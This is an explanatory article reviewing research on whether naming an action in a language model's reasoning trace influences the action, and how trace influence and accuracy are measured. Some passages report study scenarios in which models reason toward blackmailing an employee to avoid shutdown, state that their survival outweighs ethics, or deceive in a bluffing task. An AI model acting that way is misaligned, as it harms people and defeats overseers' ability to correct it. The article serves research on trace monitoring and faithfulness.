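# Whether naming an action in a reasoning trace makes a language model more likely to take it

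## Two questions about a reasoning trace: does it steer the action, and does it explain it?

A large language model is a program that continues text. A reasoning model is one that its developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out some working before it answers or acts. Researchers call that working a chain of thought or a reasoning trace, the term used here. A trace can contain action statements, which name something the model might do ("I could delete the old backups"), and stated reasons, which give a fact, belief or goal that bears on the choice ("The disk will be full within the hour"). The two usually appear together, so naming the action may have contributed to the model's choice even when a reader would naturally attribute it to the reasons. To measure that contribution, researchers have to separate it from the question of whether the trace accurately explains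 why the model acted.

### How written text gets into the action

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far, both the prompt and its own output, to compute a probability for every possible next token, then draws one, appends it and repeats. Many reasoning models enclose the trace in special markers. After the closing marker, the model writes its answer by the same procedure, with no separate component that reads the trace and then decides. The action is also text, perhaps a command that another program carries out, and the whole trace is in the context while the model writes the action.

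Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b as an agent in a small maze of text characters, where it must fetch a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, the model receives only the current map and a note of whether it holds the key, with no record of earlier moves. It writes a reasoning trace, with a median length of 1,480 tokens, and then outputs one word: LEFT, RIGHT, UP or DOWN.

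A model needs the written text for long computations. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes each token upward through a fixed stack of layers. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), information in the upper layers can return to the lower ones only if the model writes it out as a token and reads it in again. The trace therefore serves as the model's working memory. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that, in search, a single pass through the layers allows a fixed amount of sequential work, while a model that records partial results can take as many steps as the problem needs. But choosing among four directions or deciding whether to delete a folder may not require this memory. In such cases, the written words can affect what follows but don't necessarily do so.

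The trace and the action also depend on random sampling, so one prompt can yield many different traces and sometimes different actions. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Thought Branches* that a single trace is poor evidence about causes. A sentence influences an action if it changes how often the action occurs over many runs.

### Influence and accuracy

From here on, a trace is *influential* if changing it changes what the model does next, and *accurate* if the causes it gives for the action are the real ones. A trace can have either property without the other. Suppose an agent looks after a server whose disk is filling up, and it deletes the old backups.

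- Influential and accurate: the model works out in its trace that the disk will be full within the hour and that nothing else on it is large enough to matter. Had the sum come out differently, it would have left the backups alone.
- Influential only: someone has remarked in the prompt that he never saw the point of those backups. The remark tilts the trace towards facts that favour deletion, and the model acts on the case it has built. The remark appears nowhere in the trace.
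- Accurate only: the prompt contains a rule that the agent should delete old backups once the disk is 90% full. The model cites the rule and follows it. Cut the citation from the trace and the model still follows the rule, which it can read in the prompt.
- Neither: the rule does the work again, but the trace contains a story about corrupted files. The backups go with or without the story.

The answers to these two questions sometimes differ. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) planted a suggested answer in multiple-choice questions. In some models, the trace led step by step to the suggested answer without mentioning the suggestion. In others, the trace acknowledged the suggestion, but the model was already confident of that answer before the first step. The quality of the reasoning, which Nwadike and colleagues call validity, is a separate question,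 because a model can follow a bad argument and report it correctly.

Philosophers and psychologists had long before asked whether people explain their own actions accurately. Donald Davidson observed in 1963, in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". A man may have an excellent charitable reason to give to a hospital but give for the tax relief. Davidson took the reason why someone acts to be the one that causes the action. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, recalls that he was reacting against a widely accepted doctrine that reasons could not cause actions. If they can, people may be wrong about which of their reasons moved them, and Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected evidence that they often are. In their best-known example,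 shoppers compared identical stockings in a row and took the rightmost about four times as often as the leftmost. They explained their choice by the fabric, and none of them mentioned position. On Nisbett and Wilson's account, people name a plausible cause instead of recalling what moved them, and they are right when the real cause happens to be noticeable and plausible. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection have misread the stocking case. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, liken traces to such reports, while warning against the idea that models think as humans do. Traces differ from the shoppers' reports in one important way, because a reasoning model writes its reasons before it acts, when they could still affect the action, whereas the shoppers explained their choice after making it.

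Research papers on language models mostly discuss both influence and accuracy under the name "faithfulness". *CASE* (2026) calls a decision process faithful if the instruction affects the answer only through the trace, which is a demanding form of influence. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses the word to mean accuracy. Experimenters change one factor in the prompt, and a faithful explanation mentions that factor if and only if the change altered the decision. *RFEval* (2026) requires both influence and a consistent line of argument in the output. Nwadike and colleagues define faithfulness as accuracy, since the trace should reflect what the model relied on, but they propose to test for influence by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes.

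Barez and colleagues give the strictest definition of a faithful trace: the conclusion must depend on the steps, and the trace must leave out no critical cause. They add that the reasoning should be sound, but relax this requirement because a model can reason badly. They use the weaker term "causal" for a trace whose steps contributed to the answer but which may omit other causes. By the strict definition, the server agent that cites the rule but would have followed it anyway has written an accurate but unfaithful trace.

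Two papers can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the faithfulness of one model and both be right. "Influence" and "accuracy" are the safer words.

### The mention effect

The model computes a hidden state from the prompt and any text after it. This is the large set of numbers from which the model derives the probabilities of the next token, so it shapes every sentence of the trace and, at the end, the action. Each sentence, once written, feeds back into the hidden state. The prompt can therefore affect the action both through the words of the trace and directly, because the model can still read the prompt when it acts. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) illustrates the direct route with a misleading hint that changes the model's answer while the trace barely changes and never mentions the hint.

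A model's hidden state can produce both an action and the statement naming it, so the two may occur together without either causing the other. In an invented example, an agent handles equal numbers of urgent and routine server tickets. It deletes the backups in 80% of runs on urgent tickets and 10% on routine ones, regardless of what its trace says. Its traces name deletion in 90% of runs on urgent tickets and 10% on routine ones. Across all runs, the agent deletes the backups in 73% of those where the trace names deletion and 17% of those where it doesn't. This 56-point gap comes entirely from the type of ticket, not from naming the action. The same can happen with a single prompt, because an early sentence in the trace may influence both what the model names and what it does.

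Jia and colleagues call a trace sufficient if it contains enough to determine the answer, and necessary if changing it would change the answer. They argue that transcripts alone cannot establish necessity. Sufficiency is especially easy to mistake for necessity when the trace states the action. A trace that ends "So I will delete the backups" predicts the action almost perfectly, even if the deletion was already certain before the model wrote anything.

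The quantity of interest is therefore a difference between two interventions:

P(A | do(M=1), R=r) − P(A | do(M=0), R=r)

This is the *mention effect*. P(A | …) is the probability that the model takes action A. M is 1 if the trace contains the action statement and 0 if it does not, and R=r means that the stated reasons are the same in both versions, word for word. The "do", a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that the experimenter sets the text by hand. She inserts or removes the sentence herself and lets the model act, instead of sorting runs by what the model happened to write. (How to make such edits without producing a text the model would never have written is a problem in itself.)

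In the next example, the agent has one prompt and four versions of its trace. The stated reason is "The disk will be full within the hour" and the action statement is "I will delete the old backups". The figures, again invented, are the share of runs in which the agent deletes the backups.

| | Without the action statement | With the action statement |
|---|---|---|
| Without the stated reason | 10% | 45% |
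| With the stated reason | 20% | 60% |

The rows of the table show the mention effect, which is 35 points without the reason and 40 points with it. The columns show the effect of the reason, which is 10 points without the action statement and 15 with it. The reason seems to strengthen the mention effect in percentage points but not in odds, since the action statement multiplies the odds of deletion by about seven without the reason and by six with it.

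A cruder experiment would compare the full trace with an empty one and find a difference of 50 points. That figure would correctly show that the trace influences the action, but not which part of the trace is responsible. Most readers would credit the reason with all 50 points because it looks like an explanation, when in this example it supplies only 10 or 15. The trace would also be a poor account of the action even if every sentence in it were true, because a model hardly ever writes that it did something partly because it had just written that it would. Davidson's distinction applies almost exactly, since the agent had the reason and performed the action, but in most of the additional runs where the full trace led to the action, the reason alone would not have been enough.

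The definition deliberately excludes any effect the mention has through later reasoning. After naming an action, the model may write further reasons for it, and those reasons may then influence what it does. Holding R fixed excludes this effect. Requiring the action immediately, with no further text, comes close to measuring the mention effect. Letting the model continue measures the mention together with any reasoning it prompts, and that total effect could be larger, or smaller if the model reasons its way to rejecting the action.

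### Kinds of action statement

M has so far stood for one sentence. Real traces name actions in several ways:

- a passing mention: "The cleanup script deleted some old backups in March."
- an option: "I could delete the old backups or compress the logs."
- a rejected option: "Deleting the backups would be too risky."
- a plan: "Next I will delete the backups."
- an assertion that the action is right: "Deleting the backups is the correct move."

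We have no reason to expect all of these mentions to have the same effect. Language models tend to reuse words already in their context, and if that were the whole mechanism, even the rejection would make deletion slightly more likely. But the rejection should make deletion less likely if the meaning of the sentence counts. Both could be true at once, in which case only an experiment can show whether a rejection makes the action more or less likely overall. A trace in the maze that lists all four directions as options has named every action, so naming may affect each direction in the same way, and the effects could cancel.

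A stated plan can itself make an action more likely. In the text models learn from, writers who announce a step usually take it, and a model that predicts text well will have learned this pattern. An assertion that the action is right is harder to classify. It adds no fact about the disk, but a model that follows it could be relying on it as a summary of earlier reasoning, which makes it close to a stated reason. An experiment that inserts "Deleting the backups is the correct move" therefore measures the effect of a judgement together with the effect of naming the action, and its result may not hold for a passing mention.

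Action statements are easier to distinguish from stated reasons in some traces than in others. Macar and colleagues sorted the sentences that models wrote in a test scenario where the model can blackmail an employee. The plan generation category includes sentences that propose emailing the employee a threat to expose his affair. The self-preservation category includes "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which gives a motive but names no action.

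Direction words in the maze traces are ambiguous, so Okcu and colleagues needed fixed rules to decide what counts. They accepted a direction word as a candidate move if, for instance, it followed a verb of movement or stood alone like an answer. They excluded descriptions ("to the left of the door"), idioms ("pick up the key") and negated moves ("cannot go up"). They counted a choice as settled only if a concluding sentence named the move the agent finally made and no later sentence named a different one. They found such a sentence in 753 of 1,276 decisions. In the other 523, the agent either never wrote its choice down as a conclusion or went on to name a different move.

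## How researchers measure a trace's influence on the action

Macar and colleagues had the model Qwen3-8B read résumés and decide whether to invite the candidate to an interview. When its trace contained the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", the model turned the candidate down 99% of the time. Yet the sentence had a minuscule effect, because the earlier text had already all but settled the decision. They measured the effect of a sentence S by comparing the rate of invitations just before and just after it, averaged over sentences with similar content:

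effect(S) = P(yes | trace up to and including S) − P(yes | trace up to just before S)

Suppose that 98 of 100 continuations end in a refusal when they start just before the sentence, and 99 of 100 do when they start just after it. The sentence has then raised the refusal rate by one percentage point.

This difference can also understate a sentence's influence. A model that continues from just before "Therefore, the answer is no" will usually write that sentence or one like it, so the rate measured from that point already includes the sentence's effect. The measured difference would be tiny whether the sentence has no effect or is an indispensable step that the model hardly ever skips. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to change the text.

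### Cutting, altering and swapping the text

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four tests of this kind, and *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) uses all four to compare reasoning across languages. Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model that predates today's reasoning models. They gave it multiple-choice questions from eight collections, prompted it to think step by step, and collected 100 traces per question, averaging about four sentences each.

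Researchers cut each trace after every sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer from a fragment as from the whole trace, the missing sentences made no difference. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did.

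In the second test, another model rewrote one sentence of the trace to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. One question asks what share of a population owns at least four televisions if 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. When 24% was changed to 20% in the trace, the model computed 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. On all eight collections, answers changed more under this test than under truncation. But some of the changes may be due to chance, because Lanham and colleagues compared the new answers with the original ones, and a model that regenerates the rest of a trace will sometimes reach a different answer even when the beginning is unchanged.

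The remaining tests address other explanations of why traces help. Lanham and colleagues replaced the whole trace with rows of dots to see whether the model merely needed more tokens to compute with. The dots did not improve accuracy. They also had a model reword the beginning of each trace without seeing the question, in case the original wording carried information a human reader would miss. Accuracy stayed about the same.

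None of these tests separates the effect of naming an answer from the effect of arguing for it. The traces usually end with a sentence such as "The correct answer is choice (D)", so truncation removes the stated answer along with the last reasoning steps. Lanham and colleagues paraphrased only the beginnings of traces, because a paraphrase of the whole trace would still state the answer and the model would then trivially repeat it. In effect, they assumed that naming an answer strongly influences which answer the model gives.

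A blunter method is to swap traces between decisions. For 396 pairs of decisions in their maze, Okcu and colleagues took the prompt from one, attached the beginning of a trace from the other, which had ended in a different move, and made the model choose a move. The model gave the borrowed trace's move a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 and the prompt's original move at most 0.17. Telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its forced choice in only 5.8% of cases.

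A borrowed trace contains facts about where the agent stands as well as statements about actions, and either could shift the model's answer toward the one in the trace. The facts probably account for much of the effect, because it appeared even when the borrowed part covered only the first 10% of a trace, whereas the typical trace first named a candidate move about 30% of the way through.

### Resampling from a chosen sentence

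Researchers can also let the model do the rewriting. They keep the trace up to a chosen sentence, have the model generate the rest many times, and count the outcomes. This amounts to a real experiment because, with the prefix fixed, only a random draw determines which sentence comes next. Continuations that begin with different sentences therefore differ at the outset only in that sentence, much as the two arms of a clinical trial differ only in the treatment.

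Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, built a measure on this. For a sentence S they generate 100 continuations that keep it, and 100 that start just before it, where the model writes some sentence T in its place. T often repeats S in other words, which would hide any effect, so they keep only the continuations in which T differs in meaning. (An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, and two sentences count as different if their vectors are less similar than the median pair in the dataset.) The *counterfactual importance* of S is then

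importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ]

Here p(A) is the distribution of outcomes with S in place, p(A′ | T ≉ S) is the distribution with a different sentence there, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over the possible outcomes x. The divergence is zero if the two distributions match and grows as they differ more. It is never negative, so it cannot show whether a sentence made an action more or less likely. Testing the mention effect therefore also requires the difference in rates.

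A sentence may also vanish from its place and turn up again ten lines later. Macar and colleagues call content *resilient* if it keeps coming back in this way. To score it, they resample from the sentence's position and look for the closest match in the new text. If the match is similar enough, they move to it and resample again from there. The resilience score is the number of rounds the content survives. Their stricter measure, which they call counterfactual++ importance, uses only the runs in which the content never returns:

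importance++(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ S for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

where i is the position of S and Tⱼ is the new sentence at position j.

Take the agent with the full disk again, and let S be "Next I will delete the old backups". The figures are invented.

| Continuations | Runs | Runs with deletion | Rate | Divergence from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S kept | 100 | 80 | 80% | 0 |
| Start just before S | 100 | 72 | 72% | 0.02 |
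| Of those, runs where the next sentence differs from S | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0.10 |
| Of those, runs where the plan never returns | 16 | 4 | 25% | 0.70 |

Restarting the model just before the sentence that states the plan shifts the rate of the action by 8 points, because in 60 of the 100 runs the model immediately writes the same plan again. Counting only the other 40 runs, in which it writes a different sentence, gives a shift of 20 points. This is the sentence's counterfactual importance, expressed as a difference in rates. The plan comes back later in 24 of those 40 runs, and excluding them gives a shift of 55 points.

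The last figure is the hardest to interpret for action statements, although it looks like the purest. Random sampling determined what replaced S, but not which runs stayed free of the plan to the end. In those 16 runs, the model may have worked out that the log files were larger than the backups. It would then have neither written the plan nor deleted the backups, even if writing the plan had no effect on the action. A model that is going to take an action will nearly always write down the plan at some point, so plans should score high whether or not writing them down matters. The plain importance score avoids this problem, but it still includes the effect of everything in S, including any reasons.

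Both measures require a lot of computation. The traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations per sentence means more than 14,000 for an average trace. Macar and colleagues name the amount of computation as the main limitation of the approach.

### Answering at once or reasoning on

Researchers edit the trace, then either make the model answer immediately, which measures the edit's *immediate effect*, or let it keep reasoning first, which measures the *total effect*. The two effects can differ greatly.

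Bogdan and colleagues describe a case in which measuring the immediate effect misses the important sentence. DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began working toward 20 by counting four binary digits for each base-16 digit. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. In the thirteenth sentence, the model proposed converting the number to decimal and then to binary, which led it to 19. Resampling shows that the chance of a correct answer rises sharply at that sentence. Forcing an answer there shows no such rise, because the model has announced the calculation but not yet done it.

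The same pattern holds across their set of mathematics problems. Sentences that carry out a calculation rank as most important when researchers force answers, but sentences that state a plan or express doubt rank highest when they resample. Many action statements are plans, so an experimenter who only forces answers may underestimate their importance.

Measuring only the step right after an edit can overstate a trace's influence on the final answer. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b add three-digit numbers step by step and changed a digit in its working, so that 511 + 30 became 611 + 30. On average, the next number the model wrote fitted the altered digit 39.3% of the time. When the model only had to copy the finished sum from its trace into the answer, it copied an altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original. The researchers then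 let the model continue reasoning after the edit and labelled 60 of the results by hand. The model openly corrected the error in 73.3% of them and carried it through to the final answer in only 3.3%. When they used a language model to classify 3,072 such traces, the share that carried the error through was 11.7%.

A mention test with forced answers is probably prone to this second error. The model must answer right after the inserted sentence, which contains one of the possible answers, so copying is especially easy. In the maze, for example, a fixed suffix prompts the model for one of four direction words directly after text such as "the correct move here is LEFT". A large immediate effect therefore does not show that an agent would still take the action after another thousand tokens of reasoning.

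Resampling at every sentence shows how the total effect changes over the course of a trace. *The Point of No Return* (2026) does this for deception. In one example, from a task named Bluff, it reports a sharp rise in the rate of deception at a single sentence. Just before that sentence, the model is still weighing tactics ("waiting longer before revealing may be beneficial"). The sentence itself begins "Putting it all together, I think the best course of action is". It both names an action and judges it best, so the rise reflects their combined effect.

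### Text the model would not have written

Another problem with handwritten insertions is that the model might never have produced them. Macar and colleagues call an edit *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and *off-policy* otherwise. They compared the two in scenarios where an agent may resort to blackmail or whistleblowing. They edited the agent's trace by inserting sentences that might deter it, such as expressions of doubt, questions about ethics or mentions of alternatives. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from other models' traces, or taken from the same model's traces in other runs. For the on-policy sentences, they had the model write a batch of candidates at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning.

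The off-policy sentences changed the final rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little. On-policy sentences had much larger effects, up to a 100% reduction in some cases. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen points in the trace. Macar and colleagues also examined the 128 characters on either side of each insertion and sorted the model's immediate reaction into three classes:

| Scenario and reaction | Resampled (on-policy) | Handwritten | Same model, other run | Another model |
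|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: no effect | 11.4% | 24.5% | 27.6% | 26.1% |
| Blackmail: acknowledged | 21.1% | 10.7% | 10.3% | 9.7% |
| Blackmail: plan shift | 67.4% | 64.7% | 62.0% | 64.2% |
| Whistleblowing: no effect | 7.1% | 14.0% | 17.8% | 25.7% |
| Whistleblowing: acknowledged | 5.5% | 7.5% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| Whistleblowing: plan shift | 87.4% | 78.5% | 77.8% | 70.5% |

In slides on the work, Macar and colleagues attribute the gap to error correction, in which the model treats the foreign sentence as "not me" or "not relevant" and ignores or overwrites it. The table supports this only in part. The model did ignore foreign sentences about twice as often as its own, but in the blackmail scenario they shifted its plan almost as often as its own sentences did (62–65% of the time against 67%). So the large difference in final outcomes must arise mostly later in the trace, or from differences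 in the kind of shift. One handwritten sentence, "But wait, is this really the right approach?", counted as a plan shift because the agent moved from the passcode for the shutdown to the equally hostile idea of exposing the man's affair to his superiors.

The sentence that Okcu and colleagues inserted in the maze was also handwritten, and it strongly shifted the model's forced answers. The findings are compatible if text the model didn't write has a strong immediate effect that fades as the model keeps reasoning, as happened with the altered digits in the addition task. Nobody has shown this for action statements by running both readouts on the same insertions, and the maze and blackmail experiments differ in many other ways.

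### Whether models notice the edit

A prefill is text that someone else places in a model's turn. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can distinguish prefills from their own text. They wrote 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games, and kept those on which a model gave the same preference across seven rewordings. They then inserted text favouring the other option in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer or in an earlier turn. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 afterwards whether all the text was its own, it flagged 9–35% of the insertions, depending on their position, and never flagged unaltered text. More explicit questioning raised detection of altered reasoning to 95%.

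A model can resist inserted reasoning without detecting it. After tampered reasoning, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in 48.6% of cases, and in about half of those it did not flag the text as foreign. A mismatch in style mainly raised detection, while resistance depended mainly on whether the inserted text contradicted the model's preference, which multiplied the odds of resistance by between 6.5 and 32 across the eight models tested. If an experimenter inserts "I will delete the backups" and the model does not delete them, the experiment may therefore have measured how much the model disfavours deletion, even if the model did not suspect tampering.

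In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that models detected changes with very modest accuracy. They did about as well on other models' traces as on their own, which suggests that they pick up oddities in the text rather than recognise their own authorship. Wang and colleagues found something similar when testing software left hidden formatting tags in some messages. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence, and removing them changed the results.

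When Wang and colleagues only asked models to continue an altered conversation, almost none mentioned the alteration. The risk of detection is greater in experiments on misconduct. Opus 4.5 denied writing its supposed earlier turns in 88% of transcripts where those turns described misaligned actions. Wang and colleagues had no genuine transcripts of that kind for comparison, so they could not estimate how many of these denials were false alarms.

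### Whether the edit changes the mechanism

Kang and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a model may rely on a written step in an ordinary run but stop relying on it because an experimenter has altered it. The experiment would then correctly show that changing the step has little effect, but readers would wrongly conclude that the step does nothing in normal use.

They tested this on one step of the addition task. A transformer uses attention weights to determine how much each earlier token contributes to the current computation. When they altered a number in the trace and let attention adjust, gpt-oss-20b followed the altered number 21.1% of the time. When they forced the model to use attention weights recorded from untampered runs, the rate rose to 73.3%. With weights recorded from tampered runs, it was 14.7%, so freezing attention did not by itself cause the rise. The model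 also followed the altered number more often when they made the change inside the network, after the early layers had processed the original, but only in the middle layers.

In this case, the ordinary text edit understated the model's reliance on its own working by a factor of more than three. It is less clear how far this result applies to actions, because most other steps showed a weaker pattern and a decision about backups can't be checked the way a sum can. The sentence "I could delete the old backups" doesn't contradict the text around it the way an altered digit contradicts the surrounding numbers. The objection should apply most to insertions that clash with the rest of the trace, such as a sudden endorsement of a move that the model has just ruled out.

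### The controls a mention test needs

Adding a sentence that names an action also lengthens the trace, interrupts it, and may introduce a tone of doubt or confidence. Okcu and colleagues used two comparison sentences to separate some of these effects. They took 240 prefixes from the maze traces and added one of three sentences to each, always at the same cut point. The first mentioned a double-check and another look at the grid, then named the model's second-ranked move as correct. The second had a similar form but named no move. The third named the model's current top-ranked move as correct.

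The neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases. Any effect of naming an action has to exceed this background rate, and a study without this control would attribute those changes to the action statement. The supporting sentence raised the average probability of the current favourite from 0.757 to 0.989. If inserted text only disrupted the model's choice, this probability would have fallen. The shift toward the named action is what we would expect if the sentence's content influenced the choice.

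A third control is to cut the trace at the same place and add nothing. If the model is then forced to answer, this gives the baseline preference for measuring any change. If the model continues reasoning, the experimenter should generate fresh continuations from the unaltered prefix. Lanham and colleagues omitted this step when comparing answers in their added-mistake test. With 100 continuations and a true rate of 50%, chance alone will often put the measured rate off by five points or more.

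These controls don't separate the effect of naming a move from the effect of endorsing it, because the neutral sentence does neither. Researchers could separate the two effects by testing one sentence that names the move without recommending it ("I have not yet looked at LEFT") and another that recommends it without naming it ("My second choice is the correct move here"). The second-choice sentence is awkward, and a model might well translate it into the move's name internally. But if it affected the action differently from the original sentence, the difference would be hard to explain except by the name itself.

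### Patching the hidden states

All these methods edit text. Researchers can instead leave the words in place and change what the network has computed from them. In *patching*, they run a model on two inputs, copy hidden states from one run into the other at chosen tokens, and see how the output changes.

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don’t Matter*, use patching to measure what they call CoT-mediated influence, or CMI. They run a model on a question with a trace and on the same question without one. They then overwrite the hidden states at the trace tokens with states from the run without a trace, and record the fall in the log-probability of a fixed reference answer, Δ_cot. As a control, they overwrite the same number of randomly chosen tokens outside the trace and record that fall, Δ_ctrl. Any rise in probability counts as zero. Then

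CMI = max(0, Δ_cot − Δ_ctrl) / (Δ_cot + Δ_ctrl)

with a tiny constant as the smallest permitted denominator. If patching the trace lowers the log-probability by 3 and patching random tokens lowers it by 1, the CMI is 2/4, or 0.5. A score of 1 means that only the trace tokens matter, and a score of 0 means that they matter no more than random ones.

On eight small test items, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 0 on both factual questions, between 0 and 0.13 on arithmetic, and 0, 0.37 and 0.56 on three logic problems. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues interpret low scores as "bypass", meaning that the model produces the answer without using its trace. The evidence for that reading is thin because the model is tiny by current standards and the test had only eight items. On two items that scored 0, one logic problem and one factual question, patching random tokens caused large damage, so those zeros may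 only reflect the model's fragility. The scores are also averages over layers, and two arithmetic items with averages of 0.08 and 0.13 reached the maximum of 1.0 in particular layers.

CMI, like swapping traces, treats the whole trace as one block, so it can't isolate the effect of mentioning an action. Patching only the tokens of an action statement would be more informative, but narrow patches have so far had weak effects. Okcu and colleagues replaced the hidden states of the last 12 trace tokens with those from a trace that favoured a different move, and the forced answer switched to that move in 20.8% of cases. Adding a direction associated with a particular move succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. They warn against concluding that these states play no causal role, since they had no patch known to work in this model to check the method against. The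 model could also still read all the earlier text of the trace.

Bogdan and colleagues used a method between text editing and patching. They left a sentence in the trace but blocked all later tokens from attending to it, then measured how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. This isolates the direct effect of one sentence on another. The results agreed only loosely with those from resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because resampling also captures indirect effects. But attention is never blocked this way in normal use, so, as with a handwritten insertion, part of the measured change may be a response to the experiment itself.

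## What happens when the trace names an action

A single sentence is often enough to change a model's next move. In the maze, gpt-oss-20b usually switched its forced answer to its second-choice move after Okcu and colleagues inserted their remark that this move was the correct one. The remark contained no argument. How often the model switched depended on how settled it already was:

| Probability of the model's eventual move, before the remark | Switched to the named move |
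|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

Okcu and colleagues drew 40 prefixes from each of six probability bands. They left 39 of the 240 out of this analysis because the second choice was already the model's eventual move, the one it made in the original, unedited run. In the other 201, the model switched 179 times, or 89%, compared with a background rate of 9.6% for the neutral sentence.

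In the bottom row, the remark moved the runner-up ahead of the favourite in 25 of 40 cases, even though the model had put at least 95% on the favourite. The runner-up had at most 5%, so its odds against the favourite had to rise at least nineteenfold. Confident prefixes switch less often partly because they tend to come late in the trace, where more of the text already supports a move other than the one the remark names. Adjusting for position shrinks the rank correlation between confidence and switching from −0.42 to −0.18.

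The 89% reflects the combined effect of naming a move and endorsing it. The remark also mentions a second look at the grid, which implies that the look revealed something. A person who trusted the speaker might reasonably change their plan, although the remark contains no facts about walls or doors.

Traces borrowed from other decisions moved the model less reliably than this one remark. Even when the borrowed part made up 90% of a trace, its move ranked first in only 68.9% of pairs, compared with 98.5% when prompt and trace agreed. The remark had two advantages. It always contained a verdict, which many maze traces lack. It also promoted a move that the model already ranked second on the current map, whereas a borrowed trace may favor a move that runs into a wall.

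### Right reasoning, wrong answer

The maze experiment varied the remark but not the reasoning before it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) varied both the reasoning and the last line in solutions to school arithmetic problems, where the "action" is the answer the model gives. Garcia took worked solutions that end with a line such as "The answer is 24" and made four versions of each, with right or wrong reasoning followed by a right or wrong last line. He made the reasoning wrong by swapping operations and changing numbers. The model then read the solution and gave its own answer. The table shows how often that answer was correct.

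| Model and reasoning | Last line right | Last line wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, right reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, wrong reasoning | 95% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B, right reasoning | 100% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B, wrong reasoning | 99% | 5% |

For the smaller model, a wrong number in the last line lowers accuracy by 60 points when the reasoning is sound and by 93 points when it isn't. Spoiling the reasoning lowers accuracy by only 5 points if the last line is right. Garcia concludes that these models mainly follow the stated answer, and the figures support this. But the reasoning still has some effect, since the model gives the correct answer in about a third of runs when the reasoning is sound and the last line is wrong.

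This design swaps one named answer for another. To estimate the mention effect, we need to compare naming an answer with naming none, which Garcia did on 200 problems. With the last line removed, the model was right 58% of the time, so it gave the wrong answer he was testing in at most 42% of runs. With a strongly worded line stating that wrong answer, the model gave it in 87% of runs. The reasoning was otherwise the same, so naming the answer raised its probability by at least 45 points, and probably by far more, since there are many ways to get a sum wrong.

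This comes close to measuring the mention effect, although the line still declares its number to be the answer, a verdict like the one in the maze. Whether the model had written the surrounding text itself made no detectable difference, which answers one common objection to inserted text. With only the last line altered, Qwen2.5-3B followed the wrong line 69% of the time in its own solutions and 63% of the time in solutions written by others. The effect also appeared when the answers were words, at a rate of 76% on 150 common-sense questions.

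Larger models followed the wrong line less often. Three models with 7 billion parameters followed it in 98–100% of cases, two with 14 billion in 48% and 30%, and Qwen2.5-32B in 1%. These rates are only roughly comparable because Garcia used more than one version of the test. Qwen2.5-7B followed every wrong line in the strongly worded version but only 59% in the milder one, which was the version given to Qwen2.5-32B. The drop from 59% to 1% on the milder version is still hard to attribute to wording.

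Position mattered as much as size. When Garcia moved the wrong answer from the last line to a header labelled "Context" before the question, the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B followed it dropped from 59% to 2%. The number was still in the text, but it now came before a full page of correct working instead of appearing as its conclusion.

### An instruction to leave something out

In both the maze and the arithmetic test, the model had to answer right after the statement. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the model continue reasoning first, and the effects were still very large.

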